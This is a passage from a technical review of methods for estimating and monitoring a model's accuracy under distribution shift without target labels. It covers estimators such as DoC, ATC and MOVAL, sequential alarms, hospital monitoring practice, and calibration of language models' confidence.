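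3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability, and add up the products. The sum is the image's score.
4. Count the target images whose score exceeds a threshold fitted on source data, as in ATC.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a polar bear a probability of 0.8 for "fox" and 0.2 for "bear", while CLIP gives 0.05 and 0.95. The averaged probabilities are 0.39 and 0.61, and the score is 0.44. If CLIP had given "fox" 0.95 instead, the score would have been 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, FRAP would count the prediction as wrong in the first case and right in the second, whereas ATC would use the same confidence of 0.8 in both cases.

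On new subgroups of Living-17, the MAE was 22.4 points for DoC, 9.3 for ATC, 7.8 for COTT and 5.4 for FRAP. On familiar subgroups, FRAP's error was 8.6 points, compared with 3.4 for COT. FRAP's outside model, CLIP, therefore helped only on subgroups that were new to the classifier. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random probabilities, FRAP's average error over all their datasets rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points, about the same as ATC's 8.5, so most of FRAP's advantage over ATC came from the information in CLIP's predictions. Combining the two models also mattered, because treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points.

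### New hospitals and new cameras

Camelyon17 (tumour slides) and iWildCam (camera-trap photographs) test models at new sites. The table gives the MAE in percentage points from Baek and colleagues. For AC, DoC and ATC, they used the better of the results before and after temperature scaling.

| Target data | AC | DoC | ATC | Agreement itself | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
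| iWildCam | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the agreement points form no clear line. That is a reason not to rely on ALine-D, but it doesn't show which estimator to use instead. ALine-D was still the best estimator on Camelyon17, while AC was slightly better on iWildCam.

A theorem by Miller and colleagues helps explain why the line breaks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the inputs of each class follow a bell curve with centre $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$ has the source accuracy

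$$a_S=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(a_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S).$$

All linear classifiers then lie on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. For example, if the centres move 10% closer to the origin and the spread grows by 20%, the slope is $0.9/1.2=0.75$. A classifier with 97.7% source accuracy falls to 93.3% on the new data, and one with 93.3% falls to 87%.

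If the shift changes the direction of $\mu$ or the shape of $\Sigma$, classifiers with the same source accuracy can have different target accuracies. Suppose one classifier of tissue slides relies on colour and another on the shape of the cells. If a new hospital uses a different stain, the first may lose much of its accuracy and the second almost none. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that on shifts where the linear relationship fails, networks with source accuracies between 92% and 95% can have target accuracies from 10% to 50%.

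### Models adapted to the target data

Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation, which updates a trained network on unlabelled target data while it is in use, can restore the line. One common method, TENT, trains the network to be more confident on the target data by adjusting the layers that rescale its internal values so that its predictions have lower entropy.

Test-time adaptation helped the agreement method considerably. On Camelyon17, TENT raised the $R^2$ of the agreement line from 0.15 to 0.97 and that of the accuracy line from 0.33 to 0.97. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the error of the accuracy estimates from 12.0 to 2.3 points. This is probably because adaptation makes the shift resemble the simple one in the theorem. Kim and colleagues compared the directions of the class centres in the networks' last layer on clean and noisy images. Adaptation raised their cosine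 similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, from 0.69 to 0.99, and that of the covariances from 0.75 to 0.97.

The theorem explains this only partly, because it covers accuracy but not agreement. The improved estimates also predict the accuracy of the adapted networks, so they don't help someone who has to keep the original model.

Adaptation can also make a model less accurate. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) finds that as a network keeps lowering its entropy, the features of the target images first move towards the average features of the training classes, and accuracy improves. After many steps, they drift far from the training data, and accuracy falls. *COME* (2024) describes the end state, in which the network assigns an extremely high probability to a single class. The paper proposes a more conservative training objective that explicitly models the network's uncertainty, and reports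 that this kept adaptation stable.

Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, measured how such failures affect accuracy estimates. They let a network adapt to 15 kinds of image corruption in succession. With TENT, AC with temperature scaling was off by 41.1 points on ten classes and 58.3 points on a hundred. With EATA, a related method, the error on a hundred classes was 76.6 points. Estimating accuracy from how often the network agreed with its version from before the latest update was even worse, with an error of 94.0 points in the EATA case, because two almost identical networks nearly always agree.

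Unlike the failures on new subgroups, this failure is easy to detect without target labels, because the predictions concentrate in a few classes. The adapted network also does badly on labelled source data, if the user still has some. In the EATA case, the network's source accuracy was within 1.7 points of its target accuracy. But when adaptation succeeded, source accuracy was a poor estimate of target accuracy, with errors of up to 46 points.

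DoC might cope better than AC with a collapsed network. Such a network is probably overconfident on source data too, and DoC subtracts that overconfidence, but only if the user measures it again on the adapted network. A value from before the adaptation would leave nearly all of the error in place. Lee and colleagues did not test DoC because they assumed that the source data were no longer available.

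AETTA uses the pile-up of predictions to correct the estimate. It runs the adapted network several times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and measures how often these runs disagree with the full network. It then estimates the error rate as

$$\left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}\times\text{disagreement rate},$$

where $E$ is the entropy of the average prediction over a batch, and $E_{\max}$ is its value when all classes are equally common. Suppose there are ten classes and the average prediction gives 0.7 to one class and splits the rest evenly. The ratio of the entropies is 0.55, so the correction multiplies the disagreement rate by about 6. If the runs disagree on 10% of images, the estimated error is 60%.

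In the three failures above, AETTA's errors were 9.1, 5.9 and 4.2 points. It can't distinguish a collapsed network from a good one on a batch that really is mostly one class, so it would underestimate the good network's accuracy. Its errors on ImageNet were 11 to 19 points with two other adaptation methods.

Lee and colleagues then reset the network to its original weights whenever the estimate dropped. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average, compared with 8.7 points for resetting exactly when the corruption changed. But resetting whenever the estimate dropped lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points for three adaptation methods that had been working well.

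### Robustly trained networks and weak networks

A network's training can make an estimator work badly on it, even if the network never changes in use. Guillory and colleagues tested a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that alter images in many ways to make a network robust. Corruptions reduced its accuracy by 20 points, compared with 37 for an ordinary 50-layer network. On the natural datasets, its accuracy fell by 20 points, compared with 25 for the ordinary network. The special training therefore reduced the loss from corruptions by almost half but the loss from natural shifts by only a fifth.

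A line fitted on corruptions then works poorly for natural shifts, because the network was trained on similar alterations. For this network, the fitted DoC did not improve on AC, and for one trained with AugMix alone the improvement was small. Fitting the line on alterations that were not used in training could help, but this requires knowing how the network was trained.

The kind of corruption also matters. The fitted DoC did worse than AC on two kinds of blur, defocus and Gaussian, but better on motion blur, zoom blur and blur from frosted glass. Guillory and colleagues do not establish why. The correction may have been too strong, if networks already lose enough confidence on defocus and Gaussian blur.

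Baek and colleagues found that ATC in particular does poorly on weak networks. Part of the reason is that an estimate can exceed a true accuracy of 95% by at most 5 points, but can exceed one of 40% by up to 60. The position of the threshold probably matters too. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the threshold cuts off only the least confident 5% of source examples, but for one with 60% it falls in the middle of the range, where a small change in confidence can move many examples across it. ALine-D probably avoids this weakness because it combines evidence from many networks.

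### Classes the model has never seen

A classifier of cats, dogs and foxes gets every photograph of a wolf wrong, because "wolf" is not among its possible answers. Nearly all research on accuracy estimation excludes this case. Deng and Zheng, who first defined the task, required the source and target data to have the same classes, and both Deng, Tu and colleagues and Li, Zhao and colleagues keep that restriction. Guillory and colleagues also restrict their work to shared classes.

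If the classifier is calibrated on inputs from the known classes, AC is too high by exactly $uc$, where $u$ is the share of target inputs from new classes and $c$ is the classifier's average confidence on them. Suppose 20% of the photographs show wolves, the classifier calls them dogs with a confidence of 0.85, and it gets 90% of the remaining photographs right. The true accuracy is 72%, but AC is 89%. If the classifier were completely unsure about the wolves, its confidence on them would still be 1/3, and AC would be almost 7 points too high.

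ATC can handle new classes if their inputs score below the threshold. COT has no correct label for them, although its accuracy estimate will fall somewhat if a new class, such as wolves, makes the model predict more dogs.

One could try to remove images of new classes before estimating accuracy. *Confidence Score for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), which is about adapting models, sorts the target predictions into two clusters by entropy and treats the high-entropy cluster as unknown classes. This works only if predictions on the new classes have high entropy, so it would miss wolves that the classifier confidently calls dogs. The clustering always returns two groups, so if there were no new classes, it would discard the images of known classes with the least certain predictions.

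The same paper has a procedure for the opposite case, in which some source classes are missing from the target data. The procedure estimates how common each class is and repeatedly removes those that fall below a chosen fraction of an equal share. It could replace the prior knowledge of the classes that Guillory and colleagues relied on, but it might also remove a class that is rare but present.

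### Do the tests of 2025 and 2026 change the results?

Most of the newer comparisons again find DoC less accurate than ATC. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested 197 shifts, of which 190 were artificial corruptions and seven were collections of skin images from other institutions. Some classes were much rarer than others in the training data, which makes these tasks harder for DoC. The average error over the three tasks was 10.4 points for DoC and 4.4 for ATC, and averaging the outputs of three calibrated estimators reduced the error to 3.1. *ALSA* (2025) reports errors of 4.7 to 7.8 points for DoC and 1.3 to 4.6 for ATC on two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

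The June 2026 comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues covers 18 combinations of dataset and shift. The average error was 12.7 points for DoC, 12.3 for AC, 8.5 for ATC, 7.7 for COT, 6.7 for COTT and 6.5 for FRAP. DoC still had errors of 20 to 22 points on the new subgroups in all four BREEDS benchmarks.

But some of the individual results contradict earlier ones. On handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues found an error of 14.6 points for DoC and 2.4 for ATC with maximum confidence as its score. Li, Zhao and colleagues found 2.0 for DoC and 10.3 for the same version of ATC. On re-collected CIFAR-10 images, they found an error of 12.0 points for ATC, slightly worse than DoC's 11.5, although ATC had been clearly better in the other studies. Li, Zhao and colleagues used different networks and included copies saved at several stages of training. Partly trained networks are weak, so the reversal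 would fit Baek and colleagues' finding about ATC, but no one has tested this explanation.

DoC also did very well under covariate shift in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). That study adapted methods for calibration and for estimating class proportions to predict accuracy. These methods sometimes worked very well and sometimes failed badly, and one estimator became less reliable as label shift increased.

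The newer tests therefore confirm the failure on new subgroups, but they make it harder to recommend one estimator for all models. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed their method for changes of scanner, imaging procedure or site, and advise against relying on it when the population or the labelling rule has changed. They recommend labelling a small target sample when a shift may have altered the relation between confidence and correctness. If accuracy is near 70%, a random sample of 100 images gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. That is small enough to detect DoC's errors on Living-17 and ImageNet-A, but not its 5-point error on iWildCam.

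## How far can the estimates be used to monitor a deployed model?

Monitoring a model means repeating the estimate on a schedule and deciding each time whether to act on it. Take a classifier that sorts customers' emails by topic. Before deployment, its developers set aside 2,000 labelled emails as a reference set, on which the classifier has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 82%. They then divide the incoming emails into weekly batches, as Leest and colleagues describe for deployed models in general. On one week's batch of 500 emails, the average confidence is 77%. This is 5 points lower than on the reference set, so the direct DoC estimate of accuracy is also 5 points lower, at 75%. The developers can leave the classifier as it is, read some of the emails, retrain the classifier or switch to a simpler fallback. To choose, they need to know how far the true accuracy could be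 from 75%.

### Sampling error and bias

Part of the error is chance. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one email to the next, the average over 500 emails has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{500}=0.009$, or 0.9 points. The reference set adds about 0.8 points, because 2,000 emails measure the classifier's source overconfidence only approximately. Together they give a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 5-point fall in confidence is very unlikely to be chance. (ATC is noisier, because it counts examples instead of averaging their confidences. Near 80%, its standard error from the batch alone would be 1.8 points.)

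The rest of the error is bias, which for DoC is the rise in overconfidence from source to target. If this rise is 4 points, using 50,000 emails instead of 500 shrinks the batch's standard error to 0.09 points but leaves the estimate off by about 4 points.

A random sample of labelled target data gives a less precise estimate here, but it requires no assumption about the shift. With 400 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/400}=0.02$, or 2 points, compared with 0.9 points from 500 unlabelled emails. The labels have to be correct and the sample has to be random, so a sample of emails that customers complained about would not work.

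One can also express an estimator's error as the number of random labels that would give the same average error. At 80% accuracy, an estimate from $n$ random labels misses the true accuracy by about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$ on average. The direct DoC estimate missed by 7.2 points on the natural ImageNet shifts, about the same as 20 random labels would. To match 250 labels, an estimator needs an average error of 2 points. Averaging over many weeks reduces the error of the labelled samples, but it doesn't reduce an estimator's bias if that bias is the same every week.

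### When some classes are rare

A classifier can be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. A single correction then works only for the mix of classes on which the developers measured it.

Suppose 90% of a classifier's source predictions are class A, with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.95. The other 10% are class B, with an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.60. Overall, the average confidence is 0.923 and the accuracy is 0.915, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.008. On the target data, it predicts each class half of the time, with the same average confidence for each class. Its overall average confidence is now 0.735, so the usual DoC estimate of its accuracy is 0.735 − 0.008 = 0.727.

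Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues propose a class-specific DoC, which corrects each prediction by the overconfidence of its own class:

$$\hat a_T=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\bigl(c(x)-d_{\hat y(x)}\bigr).$$

Here $c(x)$ is the confidence, $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class, and $d_j$ is the average confidence minus the accuracy among source predictions of class $j$. In the example, $d_A$ is 0.02 and $d_B$ is −0.10. The corrected confidences are 0.95 and 0.60, and the estimate is 0.775. If predictions of each class are right as often as on the source data, this estimate equals the true accuracy, and the estimate from the single correction is 4.8 points too low.

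That condition can easily fail. If the classifier predicts B more often because B has become more common, more of its A predictions will actually be B. Suppose it only ever confuses A with B, and recognises each class as reliably as on the source data. If its predictions are evenly split, B makes up 86% of the target data and the true accuracy is 62%, far below both estimates. Li and colleagues call their method comparatively robust to changes in the class mix, but say it generally works best when the mix stays the same. When they restricted an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 to its two rarest classes, class-specific corrections reduced the average error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

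Separate corrections also require enough labelled examples of each class. With 60 source predictions of class B, the measured accuracy of 0.60 has a standard error of 6 points. Since B accounts for half of the target predictions, this adds about 3 points to the standard error of the estimate. Li and colleagues found that about 60 examples per class gave stable results. They suggest sharing one correction among several classes when some have fewer examples than that.

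Their tool, MOVAL, also makes class-specific versions of temperature scaling and ATC, and averages three estimators. They tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks. In the three classification tasks, class-specific corrections reduced DoC's average error by only 0.6 points, but reduced the error of ATC after temperature scaling from 4.5 to 2.9 points. DoC's main problem was probably the general rise in overconfidence, which no correction measured on source data can remove.

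### Metrics other than accuracy

If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Developers of a diagnostic model would therefore rather monitor its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, or its precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill. The F1 score combines the two.

MOVAL estimates these metrics by adding up the model's calibrated probabilities to get expected numbers of patients. Suppose a model flags 20 patients as ill, and their probabilities of illness add up to 16. It doesn't flag another 1,000 patients, whose probabilities of 0.004 each add up to 4. The expected number of ill patients is 20, of whom the model has flagged 16, so the estimated sensitivity is 80%. The estimated precision is also 80%, because 16 of the 20 flagged patients are expected to be ill.

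This example also shows why sensitivity is hard to estimate. If the true probability of illness for the unflagged patients is 0.016 instead of 0.004, the model has missed 16 ill patients instead of 4, and its sensitivity is 50%. An error of about one percentage point in those probabilities makes the sensitivity estimate wrong by 30 points, but changes the accuracy estimate by only about 1 point.

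The table gives the average errors in percentage points. Segmentation means marking a region in an image, such as a tumour in a scan, by classifying every pixel. Here, the F1 score measures how well the marked region overlaps the true one.

| Task | Metric | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Classification | F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Classification | Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
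| Classification | Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| Classification | AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Segmentation of heart scans | F1 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Segmentation of prostate and brain scans | F1 | 16.1 | 7.7 |

In classification, the estimates of F1, sensitivity and precision improved but are still too inaccurate for most decisions. Li and colleagues averaged the errors in these estimates across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. They advise treating the precision estimates as only a rough guide when the condition is very rare or its prevalence has changed, and checking them against a modest labelled sample.

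The estimates look better for segmentation, where the average error was 7.7 points, but they failed badly on one set of scans. For the prostate, the error was 1.7 points under artificial changes and 1.6 on scans from other institutions. For stroke lesions in the brain, it was 2.1 points under artificial changes but 25.5 on scans from 12 other scanners. A user who had tested the tool only on artificial changes would have expected an error of about 2 points on those scans. Ordinary DoC was off by 51.7 points on the same scans and class-specific DoC by 33.9. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and metric, so a user with a new task may not get the same improvement.

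### Setting an alarm

An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong or fail to go off when accuracy has fallen. Suppose the email developers set theirs to go off when estimated accuracy drops below 77%. With a standard error of 1.2 points, it will go off in 0.6% of weeks if accuracy is still 80%. If accuracy falls to 75% and the estimate has no bias, the alarm has a 95% chance of going off in any given week.

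If overconfidence rises by 4 points at the same time, this bias puts the estimates around 79%, and the chance of catching the fall drops to 5%. A larger batch lowers that chance further, because the estimates then stay closer to 79%.

An alarm that sounds only when it detects a fall in accuracy is also silent when it has too little data to detect one, and people may mistake that silence for good news. The test in *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the model's accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated margin $m$, and declares the model suitable only if the data contradict this. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive".

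1. On labelled source data, fit a logistic regression that predicts from 12 signals, such as confidence and entropy, whether the model is right about an example.
2. Average the predicted probabilities over a separate set of source data and over the target data. These are the two estimated accuracies.
3. Test whether the estimated target accuracy is at least the estimated source accuracy minus $m$.

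On satellite images from new times and regions, with $m=0$ and a significance level of 5%, the filter wrongly approved a model in 1.8% of cases. It never approved one whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. These results come from nearly 29,000 experiments, but they are weaker evidence than that many independent experiments would be, because they reuse the same 46 portions of data and three trained models in different combinations.

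The filter guarantees a limit on false approvals only if its probabilities are calibrated on the target data, or if the user knows how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small target sample from time to time and adjusting the margin. If the estimated accuracy is 1 point too high on source data and 4 points too high on the target sample, a margin of 5 points becomes $5+1-4=2$. The 3-point difference is the rise in overconfidence, which is now measured instead of assumed to be zero. The measurement is noisy, with a standard error of roughly 4 points for 100 labels and an accuracy of 80%.

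Other alarms don't estimate accuracy. D3M, by Nguyen and colleagues, draws many slightly different versions of a network whose last layer is random. For each batch, it finds the version that disagrees most often with the network's average prediction. It raises an alarm if that disagreement rate is higher than on nearly all source batches of the same size. With a false-alarm level of 10%, D3M detected the fall in accuracy on tumour slides from new hospitals in 89% of trials with 10 slides and 99% with 50. On re-collected CIFAR-10 images, the detection rates were 40% and 74%. Results for heart-disease records varied widely between runs, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that small batches can cause alert fatigue, in which staff see so many alarms that they stop responding.

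Another test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When the model was trained on data from before 2018 and run on later years, its performance hardly changed and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When it was trained on adults up to the age of 52 and then run on data that included older patients, its performance fell clearly. D3M detected the drop, as did the other methods.

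### Checking every week

A small false-alarm rate adds up over many checks. If the weekly checks were independent, the email alarm's false-alarm rate of 0.6% per week would give a 28% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At the common level of 5% per check, the chance would be 93%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among the checks. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, each of 52 weekly checks can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The email developers would have to lower their threshold from 77% to 76.3%. If the estimate is unbiased, their chance of detecting a fall in accuracy to 75% in a given week would then drop from 95% to 86%. They would also have to decide in advance how many checks to make.

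Sequential tests remove that last restriction. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one that Podkopaev and Ramdas developed for data with labels. It tracks the average error since deployment and raises an alarm at step $t$ when

$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon,$$

where $L_t$ is a lower confidence limit on that average, $U_0$ is an upper limit on the source error, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase. The limit $L_t$ is valid at all steps at once, so one can check after every new label and the total risk of a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

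The test detects a rise in error late, partly because the average error since deployment changes slowly. Suppose a model's error is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 30%, and the developers tolerate an average of 15%. The average doesn't exceed 15% until 100 days after the jump, and the test needs more data after that to confirm it. If the jump had come after 30 days, the average would have reached 15% in 10 days. Restarting the average from time to time shortens the delay, but every restart is a new test and uses up part of the permitted risk of a false alarm.

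Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the test to unlabelled data. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Because these predictions are poor, once the model is deployed the test tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above a threshold, rather than the average predicted error. They choose the threshold on labelled source data so that at least 80% of the inputs above it have large errors.

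The guarantee against false alarms then depends on the assumption that the share of inputs the second model flags wrongly is no higher in use than on source data. This assumption is similar to the one ATC needs, but weaker, because it only has to prevent false alarms. It can still hold when a model makes new, confident mistakes that raise no alarm.

In the experiments with artificial shifts in tables of data, the test caught 83% of harmful shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, with a false-alarm rate of 41%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each method had its own definition of a harmful shift. Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models to predict incomes from the 2014 census data of one US state and ran them on other states and years. The test caught 48% of the harmful shifts, with a false-alarm rate of about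 2%. Because it missed more than half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model still works.

### Adding a few labels

Developers who can label a few target examples don't have to choose between those and the unlabelled ones. Let $L$ be a small random sample of the target batch, with labels, and $U$ the rest of the batch. One can estimate accuracy as

$$\hat a_T=a_L-(\mathrm{AC}_L-\mathrm{AC}_U).$$

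This is the direct DoC estimate with the labelled target sample in place of the source data. $L$ and $U$ come from the same population, so the classifier is equally overconfident on both, apart from chance differences, and the bias disappears whatever the shift.

Adding unlabelled inputs to a labelled sample can make the accuracy estimate only slightly more precise. With 400 labels, an accuracy of 80%, a standard deviation of 0.2 in confidence and reasonable calibration, adding a very large number of unlabelled inputs reduces the standard error from 2.0 to about 1.7 points, which is equivalent to having about 530 labels. A second model whose output is a better indicator of wrong predictions than confidence would reduce the standard error further.

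*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential alarm based on this principle. A second model labels the unlabelled inputs, and the true labels correct its average error. The method gives the second model less weight if its labels have been unreliable on recent data. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is and however the data shift, provided the true labels come from a random sample of current data. If they arrive six months late, the alarm reflects the model's performance six months ago.

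In the main experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise, the average error exceeded the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the test using only labelled data did so at about step 800. A method using only unlabelled data raised no alarm during the run. Adding unlabelled data to the labelled data thus brought the alarm about 40 steps earlier, with about 40 fewer labels. The permitted risk of a false alarm was 25%, which is high, and a stricter limit would have delayed both alarms.

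The quality of the second model, which does the labelling, has a moderate effect on when the alarm comes. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error exceeded the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came on average at step 450 with the strongest of five labelling models and at step 509 with the weakest.

The email developers would do well to label 20 random emails every week, even when the estimate looks fine. After 20 weeks they would have 400 labels, enough to reveal a lasting rise in confident mistakes that DoC can't detect. The weekly DoC estimate is still useful because it can reflect a sudden change within days, and the developers can then label a few hundred emails at once. Li and colleagues recommend a similar manual review when estimated performance drops below the acceptable level, when different confidence scores give very different estimates, or when the estimated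 mix of classes changes a lot.

### What hospitals monitor in practice

The tests of these alarms replayed stored data. Reports from working systems mostly describe simpler checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Ten participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring their AI, many because it was still in early validation. A fairly common way to evaluate a model was to compare its results with radiologists' reports by hand.

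*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, which monitors 17 image-analysis programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team tracks how often each program runs, how often it fails, whether the images and patients have changed, and what users report. Twice, a program's weekly count dropped to zero, once because technicians had renamed a type of scan and the system no longer sent those scans to the program, and once because a change to the technical infrastructure had the same effect. An accuracy estimate would not have caught either problem, because there were no predictions to compute it from.

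The clinic also gets some labels from ordinary work. Specialists correct the regions that some programs mark, and the team keeps the corrected versions for three programs, which lets it see where each program went wrong. Outcomes that are known soon after a prediction can also serve as labels. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a New York deployment in which severe weather led more patients to miss appointments and lowered the model's AUC. Staff can measure such a fall directly because they know the outcome as soon as the appointment has passed.

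Labels from a working system can mislead too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that a clinical model's advice can change the outcome it predicts. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Leaving some patients untreated for comparison would solve this but is often unethical. The same review describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnostic labels from radiologists' reports, and notes that extraction errors add uncertainty. Such labels can't remove the bias from an accuracy estimate unless someone checks a random sample of them by hand.

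## Do the methods work for language models?

The estimators above need a fixed list of classes, a probability for each class and labelled source data. A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and may have none of these. Its answer can be a sentence that nobody listed in advance. People also often use it zero-shot (without training it on examples of the task), so there is no held-out data from the same task. The user must therefore choose some labelled questions to serve as source data.

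There are three common ways to get a language model's confidence in an answer. One can read it from the token probabilities, ask the model to state it as a number, or ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer.

### Computing DoC from answers in text

A multiple-choice test is the closest case to ordinary classification. Suppose an LLM gives the next token a probability of 0.60 for "A", 0.12 for "B", 0.06 for "C", 0.02 for "D" and 0.20 for everything else. Dividing by the total for the four letters, 0.80, gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, so the confidence is 0.75. Now suppose the model has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 88% on labelled chemistry questions, and an average confidence of 81% on unlabelled law questions. DoC is then 7 points, and the direct estimate of accuracy on law is 73%. This estimate is correct only if the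 model is overconfident by 8 points on law, as it is on chemistry.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, normalised token probabilities in this way but found a problem with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, so its probability mostly reflects whether the model will repeat its conclusion rather than whether the conclusion is right.

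Token probabilities can also be too close to 1 to be useful. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in models trained to follow instructions, token-based confidence often approaches 1 as the models get larger. As with image networks, confidence that stays near 1 barely falls when accuracy does, so DoC would be small whatever the shift.

With free text, something else has to replace the class. In some reading tests, the answer is a stretch of words copied from a passage, so each pair of start and end positions can count as a class. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, computed DoC for such answers by multiplying the probabilities of the start and end positions to get the model's confidence. If the model gives the start a probability of 0.9 and the end 0.8, its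 confidence in the answer is 0.72.

When the model writes its own answers, groups of answers with the same meaning can replace the classes. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes one way to form the groups, which is to sample several answers, measure how similar their meanings are with a second model, and group those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose that out of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. If each answer counts equally, the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The largest share can serve as the confidence, and the entropy of the shares, 0.90, is called semantic entropy. One could then compute DoC from the average largest share on source and target questions. But if all ten answers had been "Sydney", the confidence would have been 1 even though the answer is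 wrong.

### Does confidence follow accuracy?

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after preregistering their analysis plan. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. A constant gap of 9 points would not make DoC less accurate, but the gap varied with the difficulty of the questions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions, and they tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test.

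The questions in LifeEval differ only in difficulty. The model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. For guesses to be within 20 years, the average stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. For guesses to be within 1 year, the average stated confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%.

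The difficulty effect can make DoC overestimate accuracy. With these figures, if the 20-year questions were the source data and the 1-year questions the target data, DoC would be 46.3 points and the direct estimate of accuracy would be 45.7%, which is 36 points too high. AC would be only 25 points too high, because it doesn't correct for the models' underconfidence on the easy questions. Real shifts in difficulty are rarely this extreme, but a user who uses easy labelled questions as source data risks the same kind of error.

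On LifeEval, the confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, matched their accuracy much more closely than other models' did. The five tested had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the six others. Their confidence also followed the actual probability more closely from question to question, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. LifeEval may make them look better than they would on other tests, because a model can judge how hard a LifeEval question is from the question itself.

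ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared 15 models, the newest from early 2026, on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

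They conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. But its score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals, so this comparison shows little. A human tester's results are better evidence that accuracy and reliable confidence don't always go together. The tester had a Brier score of 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

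Overconfidence can change with the type of question, which matters more for DoC. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

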